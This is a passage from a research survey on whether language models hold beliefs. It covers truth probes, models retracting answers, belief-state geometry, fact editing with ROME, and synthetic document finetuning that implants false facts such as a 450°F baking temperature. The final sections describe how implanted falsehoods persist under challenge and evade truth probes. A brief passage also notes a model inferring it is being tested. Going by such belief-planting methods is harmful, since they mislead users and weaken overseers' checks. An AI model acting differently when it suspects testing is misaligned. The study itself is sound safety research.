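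Coherence was only moderate, and high accuracy doesn't make up for that. If a probe gave "Oslo is in Norway" a credence of 0.9 and "Oslo is not in Norway" a credence of 0.4, it would classify both sentences correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but the credences would add up to 1.3 instead of 1. The incoherence might come from the probe rather than the model, since a slightly wrong probe direction would also give incoherent credences.

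The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, one of a family of theories that define mental states by what they do. Marks and Tegmark's result complicates their result for use, since a direction for likely wording can also change a model's answers.

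### Neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to put every statement somewhere between true and false. But a model may have no belief about a statement because its training data never covered the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore allow a third case. Let P(s) be the support that a model's knowledge gives to a statement s. The statement counts as true for the model if P(s) reaches some threshold, as false if P(not s) does, and as "neither" otherwise.

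They criticise two other habits. One is training on labels from reference works, as though the model had learned everything in them. For example, maps show that Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model may know nothing about Bissau. The other is reading only the last token, although the relevant information may be elsewhere. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the tokens that give the exact answer.

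Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, uses every token of a statement. It first finds the tokens that best distinguish true statements from the rest. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it accepts only tokens from "Latvia", because the earlier words don't determine whether the statement is true. It then learns a direction that separates the selected tokens from all the others. The same procedure gives one direction for false statements and one for statements that are neither, and a final step converts the scores along the three directions into probabilities.

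The probe sAwMIL sorts statements into true, false and neither. It was tested on 16 open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, half of them negated. Statements in the third class used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Older two-way probes, which could abstain when uncertain, often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to favour one answer. sAwMIL did better than either approach and carried over best to new subjects.

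Steering gave a less clear result. On a scale that measures how much more an intervention affects the correct word than a random one, sAwMIL's direction for true statements scored 0.44, Bürger and colleagues' direction 0.41, and the simple difference of averages 0.16. Bürger's direction influenced the models nearly as much as sAwMIL's, although it was worse at sorting statements in this test, partly because the test included invented names, which Bürger's method was never designed to recognise.

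Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for true and false aren't opposites, and infer that models don't store truth and falsehood as the two ends of one scale. This result may come partly from their method. Each direction has to separate completed statements from unfinished ones, so both could contain whatever marks the end of a statement, and this shared part would make them less opposed. Both directions also have to exclude the "neither" statements, which differ from the rest in containing unfamiliar names. The third signal could be a response to those names rather than to a lack of evidence. Real places that a model has barely read about would test this better, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using more natural examples.

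### Taking an answer back

In most of these studies, researchers gave the model a statement to read. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, looked at answers the models had produced themselves. A model asked for a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", but correctly name another place when asked separately where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, mixed them with right answers, and let the model continue writing after each one to see whether it would take the answer back.

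The models seldom took back their wrong answers. On questions of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B took back 26 percent of them, and two other models took back 11 and 13 percent. On a harder set about celebrities and their parents, the rates were between 1.5 and 15 percent.

The models might have registered the error without mentioning it, or they might have treated the answer as correct at that moment. To decide between these explanations, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers to 2,400 unrelated quiz questions and applied them just after the model's answer. The probes did poorly at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. A separate measure of the model's uncertainty predicted these retractions much less well.

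They then steered along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong quiz answers, changing only the activations at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "wrong" made the three models take back more than 70 percent of all answers, while steering towards "right" brought the rate close to zero. Steering worked partly by changing whether the model stopped writing. Without it, Llama ended its reply straight after the answer in 74 percent of cases. This fell to 0.2 percent with steering in one direction and rose to 99 percent in the other.

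To check that the direction did more than control whether the model stopped after answering, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to go on. Steering towards "wrong" still made Llama take back more of its wrong answers, 97 percent compared with 57 percent without steering. However, only half of the answers it took back were wrong, down from 83 percent, because it was retracting almost everything, including correct answers.

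These results fit the distinction between stored and active belief. The model can give Clinton's birthplace when asked, so the fact is in its weights. But the state that is active after it answers "Hillary Clinton" marks that answer as right. This state fails the standard of accuracy when measured against what the model knows, yet it guides behaviour as a false belief would. Yang and Jia write that a model retracts only when it believes its answer is wrong, but the probes support this only as a strong tendency.

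Further training brought the state closer to the facts. After Llama was trained on examples of rejecting wrong answers and confirming right ones, it retracted 85 percent of its wrong answers. Without retraining, the original probes now predicted correctness better than before, and the original direction still controlled retraction. *Not One Belief* provides similar evidence, using a probe fitted to a model's first answer and left unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading shifted with the answer the model kept after the user replied.

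### Truth, plausibility or accepted opinion?

A good truth probe might still be tracking something that usually goes together with truth. The best-tested alternative is how likely the wording is. Negated statements separate this from truth, as do Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on likely and unlikely text. In large models, both tests suggest that truth probes track truth rather than likely wording. But a probe might also track plausibility in a looser sense, such as whether a statement sounds like something a sensible person would say.

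*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested one version of this with claims that people believed in some past era. The researchers trained one probe to separate these claims from claims that people of that era also considered false, and compared it with an ordinary truth probe. The two directions were almost at right angles, so a statement's position along one barely predicts its position along the other. The truth probe wasn't tracking what people of the past would have found believable, but the paper warns that its truth probes may still track coherence or likelihood.

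The possibility that probes track what most people say today is harder to rule out. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that truth probes capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, because models learn largely by imitating human text. Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from popular belief. Common misconceptions could distinguish them, if researchers labelled the misconceptions correctly. Azaria and Mitchell's data set includes the statement that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann cite as not clearly true. When a label is doubtful like this, a probe for popular belief could match it better than a probe for truth.

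Another test uses questions on which the public has no opinion. Hardly anyone believes either that Oslo's town hall has more than 500 windows or that it doesn't. A state that tracked common belief should therefore be low for both statements, whereas a coherent believer's credences in them should add up to 1.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe tracks expert opinion rather than truth, because the labels come from experts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took their facts from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. A probe for truth and a probe for what reference works state would get the same score on every such example. Telling them apart would require a claim that experts get wrong and that the model has enough evidence to get right, but then researchers would disagree about the label.

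A probe may track the truth or the model's own view of it. When von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on role-play, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the two coincide in their data. The retraction study separates the truth from the model's view at that moment, and its probes tracked the model's view. Researchers looking for beliefs should want this result, although it makes such a probe less useful for catching factual errors.

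How a truth direction arises in training may also affect what it tracks. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a direction. This improved its predictions because a text that has just placed Oslo in Sweden will probably get the next city wrong too, so detecting the first mistake helps to predict the second. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models showed a similar pattern. If this is how larger models acquire their truth directions, training rewards them for telling reliable texts from unreliable ones. The direction could well classify an error that careful writers share as true,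 since recognising that error wouldn't help to identify unreliable texts.

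## Do models hold probabilities about what produced their text?

If Ravfogel and colleagues are right about how truth directions arise, training rewards a model for working out whether its text comes from a reliable source. Some researchers study such judgements about what produced a text as beliefs in the sense of posterior probabilities, such as the probability that a text about Oslo is a novel. Researchers who build the source themselves can calculate the exact posterior and look for it in the model's activations.

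### Two coins

Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random and flips it several times. Coin A lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin B 30 percent. You see the results but not the coin. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives

P(A) = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.88

Here 0.64 is the chance of two heads with coin A (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.09 is the chance with coin B. The starting probabilities of one half cancel out. The chance of a third head is a weighted average over the two coins, 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 ≈ 0.74.

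A program that only has to predict the flips could store the 0.74 chance of heads without storing the 0.88 probability of coin A. For these coins, the chance of heads always equals 0.3 + 0.5 × P(A), so a researcher who reads either number from the program's internal state can calculate the other. To show that the program tracks more than its next prediction, researchers need a case where different posteriors give the same prediction.

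Now suppose that after each flip there is a 10 percent chance that somebody secretly swaps the coins. This makes the game a hidden Markov model, which consists of some hidden states (here the coin in use), the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of producing each token (here heads or tails). An observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the rule for updating it as

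η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the belief state before token x arrives. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability that the process produces x and moves from the first to the second. The vector **1** contains only ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With the swaps, the probability that the next flip uses coin A is 0.78 after two heads, and the probability of a third head drops to 0.69.

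With two hidden states, a belief state is a point on a line between certainty in A and certainty in B. With three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty and whose centre gives each state a probability of one third. Such a shape is called a simplex. The belief states an observer can reach as tokens arrive form a pattern inside the simplex that Shai and colleagues call the belief state geometry.

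### A pattern worked out in advance

Shai and colleagues calculated the pattern that a hidden Markov model's belief states form. They predicted that a transformer trained only to predict that model's tokens would hold the belief states in its residual stream, in the same pattern. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

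The researchers trained a small transformer on Mess3, ran it on every possible input, and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in each final activation to the belief state for that input. When they plotted the regression's outputs in the triangle, the fractal appeared. Two checks suggest that the regression didn't produce this shape merely because it had 64 inputs. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data also recovered the fractal in the other 80 percent, and when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

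In Mess3, as with the coins, the belief states largely match the next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. After the first bit of a group, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an observer's next-token prediction is the same whatever the first bit was. But the observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction.

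The transformer represented these belief states separately. The distances between them in the activations closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This is the best evidence in the study that the network tracks the hidden state, because a network that stored only its next prediction would have merged many of the 36 belief states. The geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. It is less necessary in the last layer, which only has to produce the next token.

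### Does the network use it?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the decoded belief changes the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the same Mess3 network. They moved the activations so that a probe would read a different belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the ones this belief implies. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better:

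| How the researchers found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after changing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that change the output correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary regression read the belief almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions barely affected the output. The reason is in how regression sets its weights. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each direction is

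w = covariance with the belief / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then get a huge weight, even if it has only a slight connection with the belief and the network ignores it. The penalty keeps the denominator from becoming tiny. The regression with the penalty found directions close to those from the search, so the network does use its belief state to predict tokens. The fractal alone could not have established this.

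### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

An observer following Bayes' rule computes each belief from the one before it, whereas attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out that a single attention layer working this way can start with the belief an observer would have without any evidence and add a separate correction for each earlier token.

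Adding a separate correction for each token only approximates Bayes' rule. In the version of the coin game without swaps, one head raises the probability of coin A from 0.5 to 0.73, a correction of 0.23. After two heads, adding the correction twice gives 0.95, while Bayes' rule gives 0.88. After three heads, adding it three times gives 1.18, which can't be a probability. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the activations just after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief state geometry in the way the theory predicted. The MLP then transformed this fractal into one close to the belief state geometry. The theory also predicted how much attention each token would get. In one version of Mess3, each token gets 55 percent as much attention as the token after it.

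Real text depends on many hidden things. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes, where an observer's belief about each one can be described with two numbers. Tracking each process separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in activations, close to the 10 that theory predicts for separate tracking and far below the 135 it predicts for tracking combinations.

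The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are random, the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks nevertheless settled on about ten dimensions early in training and used more only later, if at all. A model might therefore treat questions as independent when its evidence connects them. This would be a systematic error in its beliefs that Bayes' rule alone would not predict.

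### A hidden variable in ordinary prose

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a newspaper article, because the process that produces English can't be written down. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text as Gemma-2-2B wrote it. The model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder features, arranged in a ring. After each token, the steering had a 95 percent chance of staying on the same feature and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small student model from scratch on the documents alone.

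An observer who knows the ring and can run Gemma under all eight kinds of steering can calculate the exact posterior, and identifies the active feature 76 percent of the time. A linear probe on the student's activations identified it 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The probe matched the full posterior with an R² of 0.49.

Much of this success didn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained another student on text where the steering could jump from any feature to any other, and a probe on this student still reached 52 percent and an R² of 0.41 when the student read the original documents. Recognising the traces of each feature is part of what a Bayesian observer does, but only the remaining 0.08 of R² is evidence that the first student also learned how the hidden variable moves. In support of this reading, Jerpelea found that the two students did equally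 well on text before the first change of feature, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

The student also arranged the eight features themselves in a ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each feature and checked how well each of the 2,520 possible ring orders fitted these averages. The true order fitted best, but only in the student trained on the ring. This result is about how a model represents a concept, not how confident it is, and it might help explain why some models represent the days of the week in a circle. Jerpelea did not test either result by intervention.

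Pretrained models are harder to study because the hidden variables in their text are unknown. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape. In 5 of the 13 best candidates, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Steering gave the expected result for only one of those five, where it moved the text between the first and third person. Even so, its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best randomly assembled group. Levinson does not take this as confirmation of belief states, since the correct beliefs are unknown.

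Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten pretrained models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. Probes decoded how many sentences had passed since the last change of language with about 90 percent accuracy, and since the last change of topic with 49 percent, when guessing would give 33. Shifting the activations changed the probes' readings as intended in 94 percent of cases. But the one shift the researchers tested on the models' output had no consistent effect on which language the models predicted next. The models' predictions did depend on the schedule, so the models must have used this information in some form, though perhaps not the form the probes found.

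### Curved beliefs about numbers

Lists of random numbers are useful here because researchers know the source of the numbers and pretrained models can already handle such lists. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, a list might begin 533, 460, 689. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the bell curve.

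The researchers then compared the activations for different distributions. When they varied the mean and kept the spread fixed, the activations lay along a smooth curve. Varying the spread gave another curve. They call these curves belief manifolds. A manifold is a smooth line or surface that may bend.

The curvature of these representations affects steering. Sarfati and colleagues moved the model's activations halfway along a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 to the average for a mean of 700. This brought the mean of its predictions to 500 but also made them much more spread out, even though the spread was 100 at both ends of the line. A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve, and steering along the curve instead moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. A researcher who steers in a straight line to change one of a model's beliefs may therefore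 change another without noticing.

In another experiment, the numbers had a mean of 300 for the first thousand and then 700. The mean of Llama's predictions moved quickly to 700, while their spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. An ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one bell curve would be far slower. After 100 numbers from the new distribution, this observer would expect a mean of only

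(1000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1100 ≈ 336

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that Llama is not an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions. But an observer who allowed for a change of source would also update quickly, so Llama's updating may be reasonable. Consistent with this, Llama adapted faster when the source switched back and forth several times. We can't say that a model updates badly without knowing which hypotheses it allows for.

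It is also doubtful whether the curves show a posterior. Consider a coin that could have any bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After h heads in t flips, the correct chance of another head is (h + 1)/(t + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two flips and one who has seen 100 heads in 200 should therefore both estimate 0.5, but the second has more reason to be sure of the coin's bias. Another head raises the first observer's estimate to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.502. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests models on coins like this, notes that one cannot recover a full posterior from a model's prediction for the next flip. Sarfati's curves similarly show which distribution the model predicts, but not how sure it is of that distribution. A curve with a spread of 100 describes how much the numbers vary, whereas an ideal observer who had seen 100 of them would be uncertain about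 their mean by only about 10.

### Predicting well without tracking the source

Models' predictions are only roughly Bayesian. In *BayesBench*, predictions moved in the right direction over 100 flips, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, and larger models often became overconfident. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) claims only that one can ask whether models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, and explicitly does not claim that the models are Bayesian inside.

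Even excellent predictions wouldn't show what a model represents internally. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pretrained models sequences from hidden Markov models and found that their predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. No single known algorithm matched the models throughout. Some of the algorithms that came close predict from the last few tokens, without representing a hidden state. A small transformer they trained on a single process appeared to work this way and predicted about as well as the best method of that kind. The 36 belief states in the experiment with random bits are valuable partly because they test for something that next-token accuracy can't reveal.

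### Reading a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, extended the idea to stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy the story was from 0 to 10, then did the same for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They call the sequence of ratings a belief trajectory. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures and eventually rescues them. The happiness rating dropped when the hero fell, the sadness rating rose when the creatures appeared, and both reversed at the end.

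Linear probes could predict these ratings, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, from activations that the model computed while reading only the story, before anyone had mentioned happiness or sadness. Steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. The distance between two emotions on a map of the model's ratings partly predicted such side effects (a correlation of 0.65). This map resembled one that psychologists had made from people's ratings of emotion words.

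Bigelow and colleagues define a belief state as a probability distribution over concepts, but each rating they measure is only an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probabilities. An average of 5 could mean that the model rates the story as moderately sad, with most of its probability near 5, or that it splits its probability between 0 and 10. There is also no way to calculate the correct rating after each sentence, so nobody can check whether the model updates by the right amount. The study shows that a model keeps a running assessment of a story's mood, but not that it holds a posterior over what produced the story.

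### A credence, or a representation of uncertainty?

This sense of belief is attractive mainly because mathematics specifies in advance what the internal state should be. Someone training a truth probe has only a label for each sentence, whereas researchers using a hidden Markov model have a probability for every hidden state after every token. They also have predictions about the number of dimensions and the shape of the pattern, and any of these could turn out wrong.

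Testing this requires knowing the process that generates the text, which in practice means having built it. Even then, it can be unclear what the network's internal state represents. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same sequences, and they take the smallest one as the standard. A machine with two settings could produce the same heads and tails as two coins. A network trained on the results could not tell the two apart, so it would be hard to justify saying that it believes anything about coins.

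One reason to call the state a credence anyway is that it changes with evidence and, in the Mess3 network, determines the predictions. Also, Hofweber and colleagues' objection that training on prediction doesn't make truth the standard of correctness applies only partly to hypotheses about the source, because predicting well largely requires getting those hypotheses right. A network that put the probability of coin A at 0.5 after two heads would predict the third flip worse, so training corrects errors about the coin. It doesn't correct errors about Oslo in this way when the text itself is wrong.

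A system can represent a probability without holding it. A model that reads "the forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance" will probably represent the 70 percent, but its own credence in rain may be different. A credence should also affect more than the next token. If a model gives coin A a probability of 0.88, it should accept an even bet that the coin is A, and if its goal changes, it should use the same 0.88 differently. The Mess3 network can't show this because it can only produce one of three tokens. A pretrained model could take the bet, but studies of pretrained models have so far measured predictions and ratings. "Credence about the source" seems a fair description for the Mess3 network in a thin sense, but for Llama's number lists and stories, "representation of an estimate" is a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

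Some hypotheses about the source of a text are also ordinary claims about the world. For example, Gemini guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the secret service prompt. The probability that such a researcher wrote a prompt is a posterior about what produced the text. It is also a credence that the model is being tested, which could change what the model does. Nobody can calculate what this probability should be, because nobody knows the process that generates such prompts.

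## How can one tell that a model's belief has changed?

Beliefs are connected, so one way to test whether a model has a belief is to change it and see what else changes. Someone who comes to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will stop looking for it in Paris, and will mention it when a friend asks what to see in Rome. A model that has only learned to write "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" may do neither. Researchers usually alter what a model knows for practical reasons, such as correcting a mistake, but their results also help show whether the model had a belief to begin with.

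### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and restored one activation at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed much more to the recovery than attention did.

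Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read its name. To test this, they rewrote part of one MLP. They treat its second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values, in which a key k identifies the subject and Wk is what the MLP retrieves about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps:

1. Compute a key k\* for the Eiffel Tower by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the end of the name over 50 short texts.
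2. Search for a value v\* that leads the model to answer "Rome" when the MLP outputs it. The search penalises changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v\* for k\*:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including its inverse keeps the effect on other keys small. Multiplying W_new by k\* cancels the last factor and leaves only v\*.

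After this edit, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, treated the tower as being in Rome even when the prompt was about travelling there from Berlin. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe this as knowing a fact rather than merely saying it. Knowledge should carry over to other wordings, and it should leave other facts alone, so that the world's other attractions don't move to Rome too. They tested both requirements on GPT-2 XL with thousands of false statements:

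| | Prefers the new answer (%) | Prefers it when reworded (%) | Keeps the right answer for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

### Still in Paris

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes harder tests, most of them on GPT-2. When a prompt about Rome didn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote about the Colosseum, as an unedited model would. When the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the tower there.

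The effects of other edits also depended on the wording of the prompt. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, but the model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Another replaced "milk" with "poop" as the thing cheese comes from, which sometimes affected particular cheeses but had no effect on "fromage". Editing "cheddar" changed the model's predictions about "cheese" more than its predictions about "cheddar", even though a fact about cheddar need not be true of all cheese. According to the post, these results vary a lot with the exact prompts. Edits could also affect predictions about unrelated subjects. After a similar edit to the Louvre, a model completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

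### An association or a belief?

Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that their edits work in one direction. The model stores the link from the Space Needle to Seattle separately from the link from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits. They call what they edit an association, which seems right. When ROME edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it doesn't alter the model's concept of Rome, and it is designed to preserve most of the model's concept of the tower. The edit changes the information the model retrieves when it reads a particular name.

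Editing a fact in a model also affects other representations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares the features that contribute to a model's answer before and after an edit. When an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared and features for French history disappeared, so the edit did more than swap one word for another. One of the new features responds strongly to a passage about rival popes in Rome and Avignon.

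A belief that the tower is in Rome would also have to apply when the prompt starts with something else and leads to the tower, and it would have to rule out Paris. Failure when the subject is described rather than named isn't decisive, since a person could believe that Darrieux spoke English without knowing that she was in a certain film. But such ignorance can't explain why the model puts the tower in Rome after one prompt and in Paris after another. By the standard of coherence, the edited model has no settled belief about where the tower is.

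### What rational revision would require

Philosophers have long studied belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Revising beliefs well takes more than keeping them coherent. Hofweber and colleagues note that the beliefs an agent holds at one time raise different questions from how it updates them. An agent that learned the Eiffel Tower was in Rome and then gave up all its other beliefs about France might still be coherent, but it would have revised its beliefs badly.

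Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that anyone who edits a model faces this problem, including its unsolved parts. One of the twelve difficulties they list is that new information often leaves several possibilities open. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and nobody can say exactly what probability the edited model should then assign to Obama being American. The right response also depends on what the model believed before and on where the information came from, which an edit doesn't specify. For drastic changes, people can't even list the consequences. For example, it's unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and called it rock if the moon were made of cheese.

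Degrees of belief are also hard to identify, because a model could express 80 percent confidence that Oslo is in Norway either by giving the answer "Norway" a probability of 0.8 or by always writing "Norway, I am 80 percent sure". Researchers who want to raise that confidence to 95 percent don't know which of these to change. It is also unclear why a few training steps on one sentence should make a model revise its beliefs in anything like a rational way, since models learn from fixed data sets and get little training in updating when the facts change.

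Hase and colleagues therefore built a small world where they could calculate the right response. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements about real people and places, with invented regularities, and trained a model with 83 million parameters on them. A person's education, for example, made some occupations more likely than others. The probability that Arthur Green is an architect is then

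P(architect) = Σ P(architect | school) × P(school)

Suppose 60 percent of people from an architecture school become architects, compared with 2 percent from a music college. Suppose also that the text makes it 95 percent likely that Green went to the architecture school and 5 percent likely that he went to the music college. The probability that he is an architect is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.57. If an edit swaps the probabilities of the two schools, the probability that he is an architect falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05. A rational believer who learned only that Green went to the music college would stop thinking that he is probably an architect.

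The edited models always completed the edited sentence correctly, but accuracy on related questions whose answers should have changed fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent after it. Even before editing, the models had not learned to treat a sentence and the claim that it is true as equivalent, and editing made this worse. So part of the failure comes from the model rather than the editing method, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

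### Training on false documents

More recent work on much larger models replaces the single sentence with thousands of documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studies this method, called synthetic document finetuning. One of its false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world where this is true, including its background and consequences. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers continue training Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, which make the trained model less likely to bring up the fact when it isn't relevant.

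They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared the results with those of two other methods. One was a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible, and the other was AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing weights directly. To measure what they call belief depth, they asked three questions about each fact:

- **Generality:** does the model apply the fact where it matters only indirectly? Tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.
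- **Robustness:** does the model keep the belief under challenge? The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal resemblance:** do the activations for the false fact look like those for statements the model took to be true all along?

Models given a convincing prompt applied the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Most beliefs implanted with documents passed both kinds of test, and sometimes the model tried to persuade its opponent. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Letting a model think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference.

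Training implanted the most absurd facts less robustly. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60 percent of the variation in success on most tests. A rational believer would also need more evidence to accept a stranger claim, but would take its source into account. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to the results.

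The variety of the documents mattered much more. Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much worse on tasks where the fact mattered indirectly. Researchers therefore can't use direct questions to measure how far a belief has spread through the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Do implanted beliefs look like real ones?

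Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. Whether the facts had been implanted with the documents or the convincing prompt, the probe usually marked the false statement as true and the correct one as false, except for the most absurd facts. A researcher who relied on this probe would have concluded that the prompted models believed claims they gave up a few messages later. Like the probes in the retraction study, this one seems to detect the model's view at that moment, which the model may abandon when someone argues against it.

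In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and also used 20 true facts the model had learned in the ordinary way. They trained probes to separate the true facts from the false ones, each time holding out one fact to test the probe on. If the probe classified an implanted falsehood as true, they took this to mean that no single direction distinguished it from real knowledge.

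| Kind of false fact | Example | Escaped the stricter probes |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event within the period the data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | None |
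| Absurd falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

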